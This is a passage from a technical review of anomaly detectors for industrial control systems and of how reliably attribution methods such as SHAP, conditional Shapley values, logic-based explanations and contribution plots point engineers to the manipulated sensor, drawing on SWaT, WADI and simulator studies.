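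The effect of the split is clearest on the current release, which no longer contains the copies. With the same eight inputs and the old grades, the forest's macro-F1 was 0.976 with a random split and 0.341 when it was trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. Some of this drop may reflect real changes in the station's room, since the training data ended just after midnight and the test data began around noon. A deployed detector also has to handle such changes.

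For attack detection, Neji and colleagues used windows of 30 consecutive records, trained on the first 60 per cent of the recording and tested on the last 20 per cent. The test set contained 819 normal windows and 123 from replay attacks, in which an attacker substitutes old readings for current ones. The random forest and XGBoost labelled every window normal, so they missed all the attacks. Their F1 was 0.93 for the normal class and 0 for the attacks, which gives a macro-F1, the average of the two, of 0.465. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, raised alarms, but it flagged 19.3 per cent of the normal windows and its macro-F1 was only 0.417.

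The training data contained 18 replay windows, so replay attacks weren't entirely new to these models. To test whether the models could detect unseen attacks, the researchers left one attack type out of training at a time and measured the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack type left out | Random forest | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| False data | 0.88 | 0.92 |
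| Denial of service | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Slow drift | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| False data kept within the normal range | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Replay | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The isolation forest trains only on normal records, yet its average was as good as the random forest's. So training on four kinds of attack gave no overall advantage in detecting the fifth. Like the pipeline detectors, both forests did badly when the false values stayed within the normal range. These results are only rough estimates, because the recording contains 14 separate attacks, with just one for each kind of false data, and several altered only simulated signals.

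Studies from 2026 still use splits that mix neighbouring records. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026), which describes a small neural detector, divides SWaT records 70 to 30 with the same share of attacks in both parts, but records from one attack can end up in both. The study also tests the detector on WADI without retraining, which is a much harder test. For most of its detectors, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) pools all normal and attack records from SWaT before dividing them. It then trains only on normal records, so no attack examples leak, but the training set may include normal records from just before and after a test attack. It keeps the records in order for one neural detector and describes that procedure as stricter.

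### What a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate means in practice

Models of normal operation avoid part of this difficulty because they are trained without attack data. But such a model can detect any attack if its threshold is low enough, so a fair comparison has to hold the number of false alarms equal across models.

The false-positive rate is the share of normal records that a detector flags. The number of false flags also depends on how often the detector makes a decision, so even a rate of 0.1 per cent can produce many of them.

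| One decision every | Decisions a day | False flags a day at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 86,400 | 86 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 | 9 |
| 30 seconds | 2,880 | 3 |

If an operator needed ten minutes to check each flag, 86 flags a day would take more than 14 hours to check, and three would take half an hour. The pipeline forest flagged about 0.2 per cent of normal messages, which would mean about 173 false flags a day at one message a second.

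Grouping helps when false flags come in runs. If a noisy sensor sets off the detector for 20 seconds at a time, 86 flags become four or five alarms. If the flags are scattered through the day, grouping doesn't reduce the number of alarms, but the utility can require several flags in a row before alerting anyone. This delays real alarms by a few seconds and may miss very short attacks. It also won't stop false alarms from a drifted transmitter, which produces flags continuously.

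Some operators would find even three false alarms a day far too many. Koistinen and colleagues cite the view that one every six months can be excessive in industry. Staying below that limit with a decision every ten seconds would require a false-positive rate below one in 1.5 million. With six days of normal data, they could not guarantee a rate below one in 1,000. The rate also rose over time. When they applied a detector trained on SWaT data from 2015 to normal data from 2017, it raised three or four false alarms an hour.

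### New disturbances on a simulator and a real plant

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, with one reading every 30 seconds. The data came from the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process, with 53 signals, and a real test facility that circulates hot liquid sodium, with 143 signals. All the detectors were trained only on normal data. Blakely then inserted disturbances into recordings of normal operation, scaled to each signal's normal range. The main results are for an attacker who knows the plant and keeps every signal within its permitted range, so ordinary limit alarms do not go off.

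The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each group flagged. The four classical detectors include long-established statistical methods. The two neural detectors are an autoencoder, which tries to reproduce its input, and a network that predicts the next reading.

| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
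|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Small setpoint changes | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Related signals moved together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Replay of old readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Drift with gaps in the data | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

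The neural detectors did much worse on the real plant than on the simulator, while the best classical detector did equally well on both, except with the oscillating flow. Simulator results may therefore be a poor basis for choosing a detector. Blakely notes that Hartung and colleagues had already found much lower scores on real pilot plants in a benchmark of 30 methods.

The study provides very little evidence about tree models, however, because only one of its 11 detectors uses trees, an isolation forest in the classical group. A score of 1.00 for that group may come from another detector in it, such as principal component analysis, which learns how signals normally vary together and measures how far a record departs from that pattern. The result is also not evidence for random forests or decision trees, which the study did not test.

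The comparison is also weaker evidence against neural networks than the table suggests. Blakely did not tune them for either plant, and comparing the best of four detectors with the best of two neural networks favours the larger group. The test recordings came from the training period, so the results do not show how well the detectors would work on later data. Nearly all the plant data came from steady operation, and Blakely expects the order to reverse at plants that often start up, shut down or change products. The disturbances were added after the data was recorded, so the controllers never reacted to them.

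Even a successful detector can miss a particular kind of disturbance. One of the classical detectors measures how fast signals change. It did no better than chance on the real plant when Blakely shifted related signals by a constant amount, because the differences between successive readings stayed the same. Others in its group caught the shift easily. A utility that wants protection from unfamiliar attacks is therefore better off with two simple detectors that measure different things than with two that fail in the same way.

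A more general model does not necessarily solve the problem. In *On the Challenges of Holistic Intrusion Detection in ICS* (April 2026), Lenz, Raab and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tried to detect attacks with a large language model, which they hoped would need no manual settings. Monitoring the whole SWaT plant needed more than their 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. When they gave the model data from one stage of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly, except on the fifth stage, where the data vary relatively little. Real attacks no longer stood out, so the alarms were useless whatever their recall. The researchers also could not follow how the model arrived at its alarms. The experiment was exploratory and does not rule out language models in general.

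### Does a readable model detect less?

There is little evidence that operators must give up some readability to better detect unseen attacks on industrial plants, although much of the argument for opaque models assumes this. The neural network in the pipeline experiment was harder to interpret than a tree and missed most attacks in the categories left out of training. On the sodium facility, old statistical methods beat the neural detectors. GeCo, with its readable equations, detected most of the SWaT attacks without training on any of them.

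A small decision tree trained on known attacks is probably the worst choice for detecting unknown ones. A tree with five leaves has only four tests, so on a plant with 51 signals it uses at most four of them. An attack that leaves those signals unchanged cannot affect its output. A forest can use nearly all the signals, so it has a better chance of responding to a new attack, although it will often still label the record normal. GeCo's equations are as readable as a small tree, but together they cover the whole plant.

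Using a readable model probably reduces detection of unseen attacks only a little, while training only on known attacks reduces it a lot. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these studies compared a small tree, a forest and a readable model of normal operation on the same unseen attacks.

Recent comparisons with newer models don't fill this gap. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) reports that a neural network combined with XGBoost outperformed a random forest when some training labels were wrong. But both models use trees, since XGBoost classifies the features that the network extracts. The forest was also a poor baseline, because its macro-F1 rose from 0.755 with correct labels to 0.856 when the researchers corrupted the training data at a level of 30 per cent, even though it detected fewer of the target events.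 It was given 750 raw values per record, and might have done much better with a few summaries of each window, such as its average and trend.

Another possible competitor is TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on many tables. It takes labelled records as input and classifies new ones without further training. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it averaged 0.854 across 49 general datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. The advantage is small, and the datasets were not recordings of plants under attack. The closest comparison to industrial monitoring is *Optimizing IoT Intrusion Detection with Tabular Foundation Models for Smart City Forensics* (2026), which tests TabPFN against a random forest and boosted trees on data from internet-connected devices. According to that study, TabPFN works best with fewer than 10,000 records, so it would have to use a sample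 of about 2 per cent of SWaT's records. It also needs labelled attacks, and there is no obvious reason why it would recognise a type missing from them.

### A test that could settle the matter

A convincing test would use process data and leave whole types of attack out of training, as Kus and colleagues did with network traffic. All training data would come from before the test period. The test would compare a small tree, a random forest, boosted trees and TabPFN with an isolation forest, GeCo and a neural network that predicts the next reading. Every model would get the same recent history, which is needed to detect a frozen level. The researchers would set each model's threshold on separate normal data to allow, say, one false alarm a day, then count the false alarms in the test period.

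Studies should report the number of attacks detected as their main result, because scores based on individual records can be very misleading. In the SWaT recording that Koistinen and colleagues used, one long attack accounts for more than 40 per cent of all attack records. Three simple neural detectors had F1 scores of 0.71 or 0.72 but found only five or six of the 41 attacks. With a different threshold, the researchers' own detector found 20 attacks but had an F1 score of 0.03, because it flagged sudden changes rather than every record of an attack.

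Existing recordings contain too few attacks for a precise answer. If a detector finds 60 per cent of 32 attacks, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 43 to 77 per cent. With 150 attacks, the range would narrow to about 52 to 68 per cent, which is enough to reveal a large difference between models. Collecting that many on a testbed would take months. Blakely's method of adding disturbances to real recordings could produce them quickly, but the test would still need some attacks on a running plant, where the controllers respond and the effects spread to other signals.

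## When an attribution is right about the model and wrong about the plant

For the tank alarm, with its high level and open valve, TreeSHAP gave the level a score of 0.60 and the valve 0.28. Both scores are exact, but they could be quite different for the same detector and alarm if someone chose other records to compare the alarm with, or made another assumption about signals that have not been revealed to the detector. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution depends on choices like these and that researchers should report them. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the signals in the same order.

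### The choice of background data

The scores of 0.60 and 0.28 come from comparing the alarm with a mixture of attack-free records. If the utility instead uses only background records with a full tank and a closed valve, the level in the alarm matches the background, so revealing it does not change the output and its score is 0. Revealing the valve raises the output from 0.10 to 0.90, so the valve scores 0.80 and the engineer goes to the valve. If the background contains only records of the tank filling, with a low level and an open valve, the level scores higher than the valve.

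| Background data | Level | Valve |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of attack-free records | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Full tank, valve closed | 0 | 0.80 |
| Tank filling, valve open | 0.90 | 0 |

Each row is correct for its own comparison. The full-tank background is more useful if an intruder has forced the valve open on a full tank, and the filling background is more useful if the level transmitter has drifted while the tank is filling. The engineer doesn't know which has happened when the alarm goes off, so it makes sense to calculate attributions against both backgrounds. If the results differ as sharply as they do here, the detector is reacting to the combination of the two readings, and she should check both components.

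*ShaTS* used 500 background records from the SWaT water treatment testbed, of which 12.1 per cent were attacks, the same share as in the original data. In the tank example, a background with 10 per cent attacks lowered the scores only slightly, to 0.56 and 0.24. But if most of the background came from attacks with a full tank and an open valve, both scores would be close to 0, because the alarm would resemble most of the background. An operator wants to know how the plant differs from normal operation, which is a good reason to leave attacks out of the background.

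### Values that never occur together

When TreeSHAP substitutes only the level into the background records, half of them describe a full tank with an open valve, which never occurs in normal operation. This does little harm here because the training data contained attacks with this combination. In a plant with 50 signals, many of the substituted records would describe states that nobody has recorded, such as a strong flow through a closed valve with the pump off. A forest still returns an output for these states, which depends on where its thresholds happen to lie, and TreeSHAP averages that output into the attribution.

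An alternative is to average only over background records that match the revealed signals.

| Signals revealed | Matching background records | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.02 |
| Level only | Full tank, valve always closed | 0.10 |
| Valve only | Valve open, level always low | 0 |
| Both | None, so the alarm's own output | 0.90 |

The level now adds 0.08 if it comes first and 0.90 if it comes second, an average of 0.49. The valve adds −0.02 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, an average of 0.39. The level still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.10.

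Researchers call the original version interventional because it sets signals to new values regardless of the others, and they call the alternative conditional. Sarpong and Commey note that the two are guaranteed to agree only if the signals are independent, which they never are in a plant. Dominik Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional version, arguing that an explanation of a model should describe what happens when its inputs change. Kjersti Aas and colleagues defend the conditional version because it does not rely on the model's output for unrealistic inputs.

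The conditional version can give credit to an input that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates this with a model that uses only one of two related inputs. In a plant, this might be a detector that reads a pump's state but not the flow meter. Suppose the output is 1 when the pump is on and 0 when it is off, the pump is on half the time, and the flow meter agrees with the pump's state 90 per cent of the time. When the pump is on and the meter shows flow, the conditional version gives the pump 0.30 and the flow meter 0.20, while the interventional version gives them 0.50 and 0.

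*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right version depends on the purpose, which seems reasonable. A developer who wants to know why the detector raised a false alarm needs the interventional version, since a score for a flow meter the detector doesn't use would be misleading. An engineer looking for the part of the plant that is behaving oddly may learn something from the conditional version, but a high score doesn't prove that the detector used that signal.

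In SHAP, the Python library most people use for TreeSHAP, the calculation with user-chosen background records is interventional. The calculation that uses the training records is a compromise between the interventional and conditional versions. For the tank tree, if the level is known, it averages the valve only over records with that level, as the conditional version would. If only the valve position is known, it weights the level branches by all the training records, whatever their valve position, and gives 0.18. If the valve was open in 500 of the 800 low-level training records, matching on the open valve would give 0.15. The difference is small here, but a tree that tests the valve first could produce different scores even if it made the same predictions.

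With 40 signals, hardly any past record matches the current one on every reading. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses similar records instead. For each signal, the method finds the three stretches of normal data in which the other signals were most like the present ones. It replaces the signal with its values from those stretches and measures how far the detector's output falls. In the tank example, the level is normally low when the valve is open, so replacing the level lowers the output from 0.90 to 0, and the level scores 0.90. The valve is normally closed when the tank is full, so replacing the valve position lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.10, and the valve scores 0.80. Each score has a clear meaning for an engineer, although the scores are not Shapley values and don't add up to the output.

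On SWaT, the method's three highest-scoring signals included, on average, 54 per cent of the signals manipulated in an attack, compared with 39 per cent for ShaTS and 6 per cent for KernelSHAP, a general-purpose program that estimates Shapley values by sampling. But the methods differ in more than their background data. When Mishra and colleagues changed only the background, from random normal records to similar ones, they showed a clearer picture for an example but gave no overall score. The detectors were neural networks, so the size of the benefit for a forest is unknown.

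Mishra and colleagues also prove that an unmatched background can distort a score by at most the maximum steepness of the detector's output multiplied by the distance between the matched and unmatched values. This limit doesn't help with a tree, because its output jumps at each threshold and so has no maximum steepness. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the related point that Shapley values are stable only if the model is. With the valve open, raising the tank's level from 799 to 801 millimetres changes the level's score from −0.10 to 0.60.

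### Several sensors for one quantity

Important tanks often have more than one level sensor. Suppose a forest receives three level signals, all high, and a third of its trees use each one. In every tree, the level signal has an attribution of 0.60 and the valve has 0.28. Averaged over the forest, each level signal has only 0.20, while the valve, which every tree uses, still has 0.28 and ranks first. The forest's output is the same as it would be with one level signal, but an engineer who follows the ranking would check the valve first.

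The remedy is to treat the three level signals as one and reveal them together. The calculation is then the same as for a single sensor, so the level again gets 0.60. Adding the three separate scores would give the same result here, because no tree uses more than one of the three signals.

Adding up the scores of a sensor's signals can misstate the sensor's contribution. Suppose a detector reads the current level, its average over five minutes and the valve position. It outputs 0.90 if both level values are high and the valve is open, and 0 otherwise. If the background contains only low levels and closed valves, all three signals must be revealed before the output rises, so each gets 0.30. The level sensor's total is then 0.60 and the valve's is 0.30, only because the level appears in the data twice. If the two level signals are revealed together, the sensor and the valve get 0.45 each, which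 better reflects that the alarm needs both.

ShaTS groups signals in this way before calculating their scores. Its detector read 10 seconds of data with 69 inputs per second, or 690 values, from 44 sensors and actuators. Of the 21 attacks that the detector found, grouping beforehand identified the right sensor or actuator in 14, compared with 6 for adding up ordinary SHAP scores. It identified the right stage of the plant in 19, compared with 8. Some of the improvement may have come from better estimates, because ordinary SHAP estimated 690 scores from 3,428 sets of inputs, while ShaTS estimated 44 scores and used up to 880 sets for each. TreeSHAP doesn't estimate scores from samples, so a forest would probably gain less from grouping.

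The conditional version also has a problem with duplicates. Adding a second level sensor that always agrees with the first, but that the detector doesn't read, changes the conditional scores from 0.49 for the level and 0.39 for the valve to 0.18 for each level sensor and 0.53 for the valve. The unused sensor thus moves the valve into first place. The interventional version still gives 0.60 to the sensor that the detector reads and 0 to its duplicate. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves more generally that exact Shapley values can differ between redundant features. Chance can determine which of several similar signals a tree uses, which may partly explain why Subasi and colleagues found different top features with different random seeds.

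Grouping also loses detail, because a single score for "tank level" doesn't show which of three transmitters is wrong. The engineer has to compare their readings, but that is usually quick, and she would want to do it anyway.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Suppose the staff of a testbed carry out all their attacks between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m., and the data include the hour. An attack classifier can then do well by learning to raise alarms in the middle of the day. For an alarm at 11 a.m., the attribution might be 0.70 for the hour and 0.05 for the level. This describes the model accurately but gives the engineer nothing to inspect. It is very useful to the developer, because it shows that she should remove the hour and retrain the model.

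A shortcut is harder to notice when it involves a real sensor, such as a thermometer in water that is warmer at midday. The engineer would then follow the attribution to a working thermometer and might conclude that the alarm was false while an attacker was emptying a tank elsewhere.

SWaT's timetable creates a similar risk, since seven days of normal operation came before four days with attacks. If a researcher trains a classifier on all 11 days, any signal that drifted between the two periods helps to separate most of the normal records from the attacks. ShaTS avoided this by using only the part of the data that contains attacks. But it divided that part into segments of 1,000 seconds and took training and test records from each segment, separated by gaps of 50 seconds. A long attack could therefore appear in both the training and test records, and the detector could recognise it by an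 incidental detail. The 14 correct attributions suggest that the detector often used the manipulated signal anyway, but they don't show that it would in a new attack.

A single attribution rarely reveals this kind of shortcut, so it is better to compare attributions for many recorded attacks on different components. If the same thermometer ranks first for attacks on a pump, a valve and a chlorine sensor, the model has probably learned something about the recording. The interventional version suits this check, because the conditional version could spread the thermometer's score over other signals that change with the time of day. Removing the thermometer may not remove the shortcut, because the model could infer the time of day from another signal. Tolay's XGBoost model similarly performed almost as well without its most important feature.

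### Can an irrelevant signal rank first?

The problems so far come from the data or the choice of background, but Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that the method itself is flawed. They call a signal relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of signals whose values guarantee the model's decision, whatever values the other signals take. They show that an irrelevant signal can get a higher score than a relevant one, and that a relevant signal can get a score of 0.

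*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) illustrates this with a small decision tree. With its outputs reversed, the tree could be a detector for a plant where a supply valve should be open and exactly one of three pumps should be running. It outputs 0 in that state and 1, an alarm, in any other. Suppose it raises an alarm because the valve is open but no pump is running. The three idle pumps guarantee the alarm whether the valve is open or closed, so the pumps are relevant and the valve is irrelevant. If all 16 combinations of valve and pump states are equally common in the background data, each pump has an attribution score of 0.12 and the valve has −0.17, so the irrelevant valve's score is the largest in magnitude.

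The valve gets a negative score because an open valve makes a normal state possible, which lowers the average output from 0.81 to 0.63. An operator tracing an alarm would start with the positive scores and check the pumps. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence of the scores because the valve plays no part in the decision in either direction. That is true, but a ranking by positive scores would still lead the operator to the cause.

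They examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7 per cent of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one record, but this happened for only about 10 per cent of all records. When they required the two scores to have the same sign, it happened for about 1 per cent, which suggests that signs matter. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of yes-or-no variables. The percentages may not hold for trained detectors, because training doesn't pick functions at random.

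Another reply is that the scores depend on the background. The critics usually assume that all input values are equally likely and independent, as *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) states. Suppose instead that the background for the pump example contains only normal operation, with the valve open and each pump running a third of the time. The valve then gets a score of 0 and each pump gets 0.33, as they should.

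A realistic background doesn't always solve the problem. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a tree with only two features. Rescaled, it could be a detector whose output is 0.75 whenever a drain valve is open. When the valve is closed, the output is 1 if a pump is running and 0 if it is off. For an alarm with the valve open and the pump running, the valve alone fixes the output at 0.75, but with equally likely inputs it gets an attribution of 0 and the pump gets 0.125. With a background in which the valve is closed and the pump is off, the valve gets 0.25 and the pump 0.50, so the pump still ranks first.

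But the pump is irrelevant only if the aim is to explain why the output is exactly 0.75. An operator wants to know why the output is above the alarm threshold of 0.5, and either the open valve or the running pump would be enough to put it there. If she were told only about the valve and closed it, the output would rise to 1. In this case the Shapley values are the more useful warning.

Létoffé and colleagues quote a different defence of SHAP, that it has contributed to discoveries published in leading journals, and rightly answer that popularity cannot establish rigour. The argument that only Shapley values have certain desirable properties is also weaker than it sounds. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which explains answers to database queries, points out that the meaning of these properties depends on how one turns the question into a game. For plant alarms, a stronger defence would be evidence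 that the rankings identify the right component.

### Explanations based on logic

The critics propose replacing scores with minimal sets of signals whose values guarantee a decision, which they call abductive explanations. For a decision tree, a program can find one quickly. It starts with the signals on the path to the alarm and drops them one at a time, putting a signal back if the record could reach a leaf with a different decision without it. For the tank, dropping either the level or the valve makes a normal leaf reachable, so the explanation needs both.

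Finding a minimal set of signals that guarantees the alarm can improve on reading the tree's path. Suppose a tree first tests whether a pump is running, then raises an alarm on either branch if the level is above 1,800 millimetres. When the pump is running, the path is "pump running and level above 1,800", but the level alone guarantees the alarm. A related method finds the minimal sets of signals that would have to change for the tree not to raise the alarm.

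Random forests are harder to explain in this way because the decision depends on many trees. Finding a minimal set can take a long time even with specialised logic software, and there may be many such sets. With the three level sensors, any two high readings and the open valve guarantee an output above 0.5, so there are three equally valid explanations. In *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) observe that one explanation may not be enough, while the full list may be too long to understand. So they combine the explanations into scores, which brings back the need for a ranking.

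Létoffé and colleagues argue in *The Explanation Game* (2025) that the flaws in Shapley scores come entirely from using the model's average output to measure what a set of signals contributes. Their corrected scores are still Shapley values, but a set of signals counts as 1 if it guarantees the decision and 0 if it doesn't, so an irrelevant signal always gets 0. For the tank, the level and the valve get 0.50 each, since both are necessary. With three level sensors, the valve keeps 0.50 and each level signal gets 0.17, so the corrected scores also need grouping.

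On general datasets, Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features according to SHAP with the top five according to the corrected scores, using a measure that is 1 for identical rankings. Agreement averaged 0.84 and 0.70 on two datasets with decision trees, and between 0.05 and 0.17 on three with boosted trees. The decision-tree datasets had only four and six features, so some agreement was likely by chance. The low figures show that the two methods measure different things, but not which method would help an operator find a broken valve.

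Logic-based explanations can also involve impossible combinations. A guarantee that covers every conceivable input also covers a strong flow through a closed valve, so an explanation may include a signal only to rule out states that the plant can't reach. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* that a guarantee always exists for records with a fixed number of signals, but in the worst case it needs the whole record. Checking only recorded data usually gives shorter explanations, but the guarantee then holds only for those records.

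Like an attribution, even a guaranteed explanation of the tank alarm would be the same whether the cause was a drifting transmitter or a forced valve.

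## How often does an attribution name the right component?

Researchers can use the notes on the SWaT and WADI attacks to count how often an attribution ranks the manipulated component first. Early results were encouraging but covered few attacks. Kravchik and Shabtai correctly located eight of ten SWaT attacks by looking at up to four signals with the largest prediction errors, and Hwang and Lee succeeded on the two attacks they tried. Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations and found that the top-ranked signal was the manipulated one in at most 39 per cent of detected cases.

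### A test on 156 manipulations

Of these manipulations, 67 came from SWaT and WADI and 89 from the simulated Tennessee Eastman process. When an attack changed several signals, each change counted separately. In the simulator, the researchers shifted one signal at a time by two, three or five standard deviations and let the process react. They lost 11 of 100 runs because the simulated plant shut down.

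None of the five detectors was tree-based, so the experiment gives no direct figure for decision trees or random forests. Three were neural networks that predict the next record, one convolutional (CNN) and two recurrent (GRU and LSTM). The other two were statistical. AR predicts each signal from its last ten values, and PASAD measures how far each signal's recent behavior departs from its usual pattern.

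The table shows how a simple ranking by each signal's error did at the moment of the first alarm.

| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right signal first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

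AvgRank is the manipulated signal's position in the ranking divided by the number of signals, averaged over all detected manipulations. Seventh place among 50 signals gives 0.14, and a random ranking would average about 0.5. The rankings are better than random, but even the neural networks would place the manipulated signal 14th to 19th on average in a plant with 100 signals. A few very bad rankings can raise this average a lot. The CNN put the right signal first more often than the GRU did but had a worse AvgRank.

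The percentages also exclude the manipulations that a detector missed. Across all 156 manipulations, the CNN raised an alarm and ranked the right signal first in 26 per cent, and the GRU and LSTM did so in 17 per cent.

Some attacks may have been detected by chance, and there is no reason to expect a correct attribution for an alarm that the attack didn't cause. An attack counted as detected if a single record exceeded the threshold, as 0.05 per cent of normal records also would. With one record per second, a ten-minute attack that left no trace in the data would still be counted as detected 26 per cent of the time if the records were independent. For AR and PASAD, with a threshold that 0.5 per cent of normal records exceeded, the figure is 95 per cent. The true chances are lower because unusual records tend to come in runs.

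Fung and colleagues also suggest that AR and PASAD do poorly because both treat every signal separately. If a false level reading makes a pump start at an odd time, the pump's behaviour looks just as abnormal as the level reading.

More elaborate attribution methods did not help at the moment of the alarm. The researchers compared eight, including LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and saliency maps, and tested the best three further. For every network, all three had a worse AvgRank than the raw errors, between 0.19 and 0.26. This was surprising because the same methods had done very well in an artificial test, where the researchers shifted one signal in a stretch of normal data by two standard deviations. With the CNN on SWaT, the shifted signal ranked 16th on average by raw error, but third or fourth with saliency maps, SHAP and LEMNA. In that test, however, no other signal reacted to the change.

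### Too early or too late

In SWaT attack 10, as numbered by Fung and colleagues, testbed staff raised the reading of AIT504, a chemical sensor, to 16, which made the reverse osmosis stage shut down. The sensor's prediction error was too small to set off the GRU detector. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the shutdown had moved other signals away from their expected values. By then many signals looked abnormal, and AIT504 no longer stood out.

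When an alarm comes early, the attribution method instead has too little attack data to work with. The network's input covers 50 records, so if the alarm comes ten records into an attack, 40 records show normal operation and only ten contain the manipulation. The researchers grouped the CNN's detections by how long each took and calculated an AvgRank for each group.

| First alarm, in records after the start | Manipulations | Raw error | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
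|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | 52 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| 50 to 99 | 10 | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| 100 or more | 41 | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |

Half of the alarms were early, and LEMNA's rankings for them were not much better than chance. Saliency maps and SHAP got worse again for late alarms, as expected if the disturbance had spread, but raw errors and LEMNA did not. With this network, early alarms therefore reduced attribution accuracy more than late ones did. The comparison is rough because the groups contain different attacks and the middle group has only ten.

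For a fair comparison, Fung and colleagues recalculated every attribution on the 50 records from the start of the manipulation. LEMNA's AvgRank improved from 0.246 to 0.112 for the CNN, from 0.242 to 0.083 for the GRU and from 0.236 to 0.107 for the LSTM. LEMNA now clearly beat the raw errors, whose AvgRank hardly changed for the GRU and LSTM.

Operators can't choose this window because they don't know when an attack began, but they may not need to. When the researchers left out the early alarms and used the moment of the alarm for the rest, LEMNA's AvgRank was between 0.10 and 0.12 for all three networks. Most of the gain seems to come from having a window full of manipulated data, which a program can get by waiting. With a realistic choice of time, the best results came from combining methods 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. A sensible display would therefore show a provisional ranking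 at once and replace it half a minute later.

*ShaTS* can score the seconds in a window instead of the signals, which gives a way to look for when an attack started. The latest seconds in the window scored highest as an attack began, and the earliest scored highest as it ended. But the window was only ten seconds long, so this method could not have dated an attack that began 100 seconds before the alarm.

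An investigator working from stored data can try several starting times for the window. When the window began with the manipulation, LEMNA was about as accurate for manipulations that the CNN had missed (0.106) as for those it had detected (0.112). This could help a utility that learns of an intrusion from the police a week later, though not an operator who never gets an alarm.

### How a fault smears over healthy sensors

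A healthy component can look abnormal because its reading has changed. When a false level reading makes the controller close a valve, the flow stops and the pressure falls, and the flow and pressure sensors report this correctly. A model can also assign a large error to a sensor whose reading hasn't changed. Process engineers call this smearing, and they described it long before anyone applied neural networks to SWaT.

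Contribution plots, which divide an alarm from principal component analysis among the signals, can implicate a signal that behaved normally. In *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000) used two temperatures and a pressure from a heating system that normally rise and fall together. They fitted a model to 45 normal batches, then simulated a batch in which one temperature and the pressure suddenly jumped. The second temperature stayed exactly on its usual course, but the model gave it large errors too.

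For example, suppose three sensors normally agree, and each is scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A model with one component reconstructs each sensor's reading as the average of the three readings.

| Readings | Reconstruction | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 4, 1, 1 |
| 3, 3, 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 |

With one false reading, the right sensor ranks first, although the healthy ones receive a third of the total error. With two false readings, the model ranks the healthy sensor first, even though the raw readings would have pointed to the right pair. But the three readings would be the same if the plant were really running high and the third sensor had stuck at 0. The model's ranking would then be correct, and no calculation on these three signals can distinguish the two situations.

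Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, showed that smearing affects all three general methods of calculating contributions. Each signal's contribution includes a weighted sum of all the signals, and the weights tend to be larger for correlated signals. In their simulation of a process with six sensors, the method that uses squared errors, as in the table, identified the right sensors at most 7 per cent of the time when two were faulty. Ranking the sensors by how far their readings were from normal did better overall than any of the contribution methods, which had an advantage only for small faults in a single sensor.

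In *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, Alcala and Qin showed that traditional contributions can fail to identify the faulty sensor even when it is the only one and its fault is large. Their alternative measures how much of the alarm would disappear if the model corrected one signal. It reliably identifies a single large fault. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that this guarantee does not extend to two faults, and they advise engineers to use contributions only when the model's components have a clear physical meaning.

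Contribution rankings are still in use. *OperAItor* (2026) describes AI agents that keep a chemical process running despite faults. The system monitors 42 features with principal component analysis and ranks the variables by their contributions. A smeared ranking could lead such a system to change equipment that is working properly.

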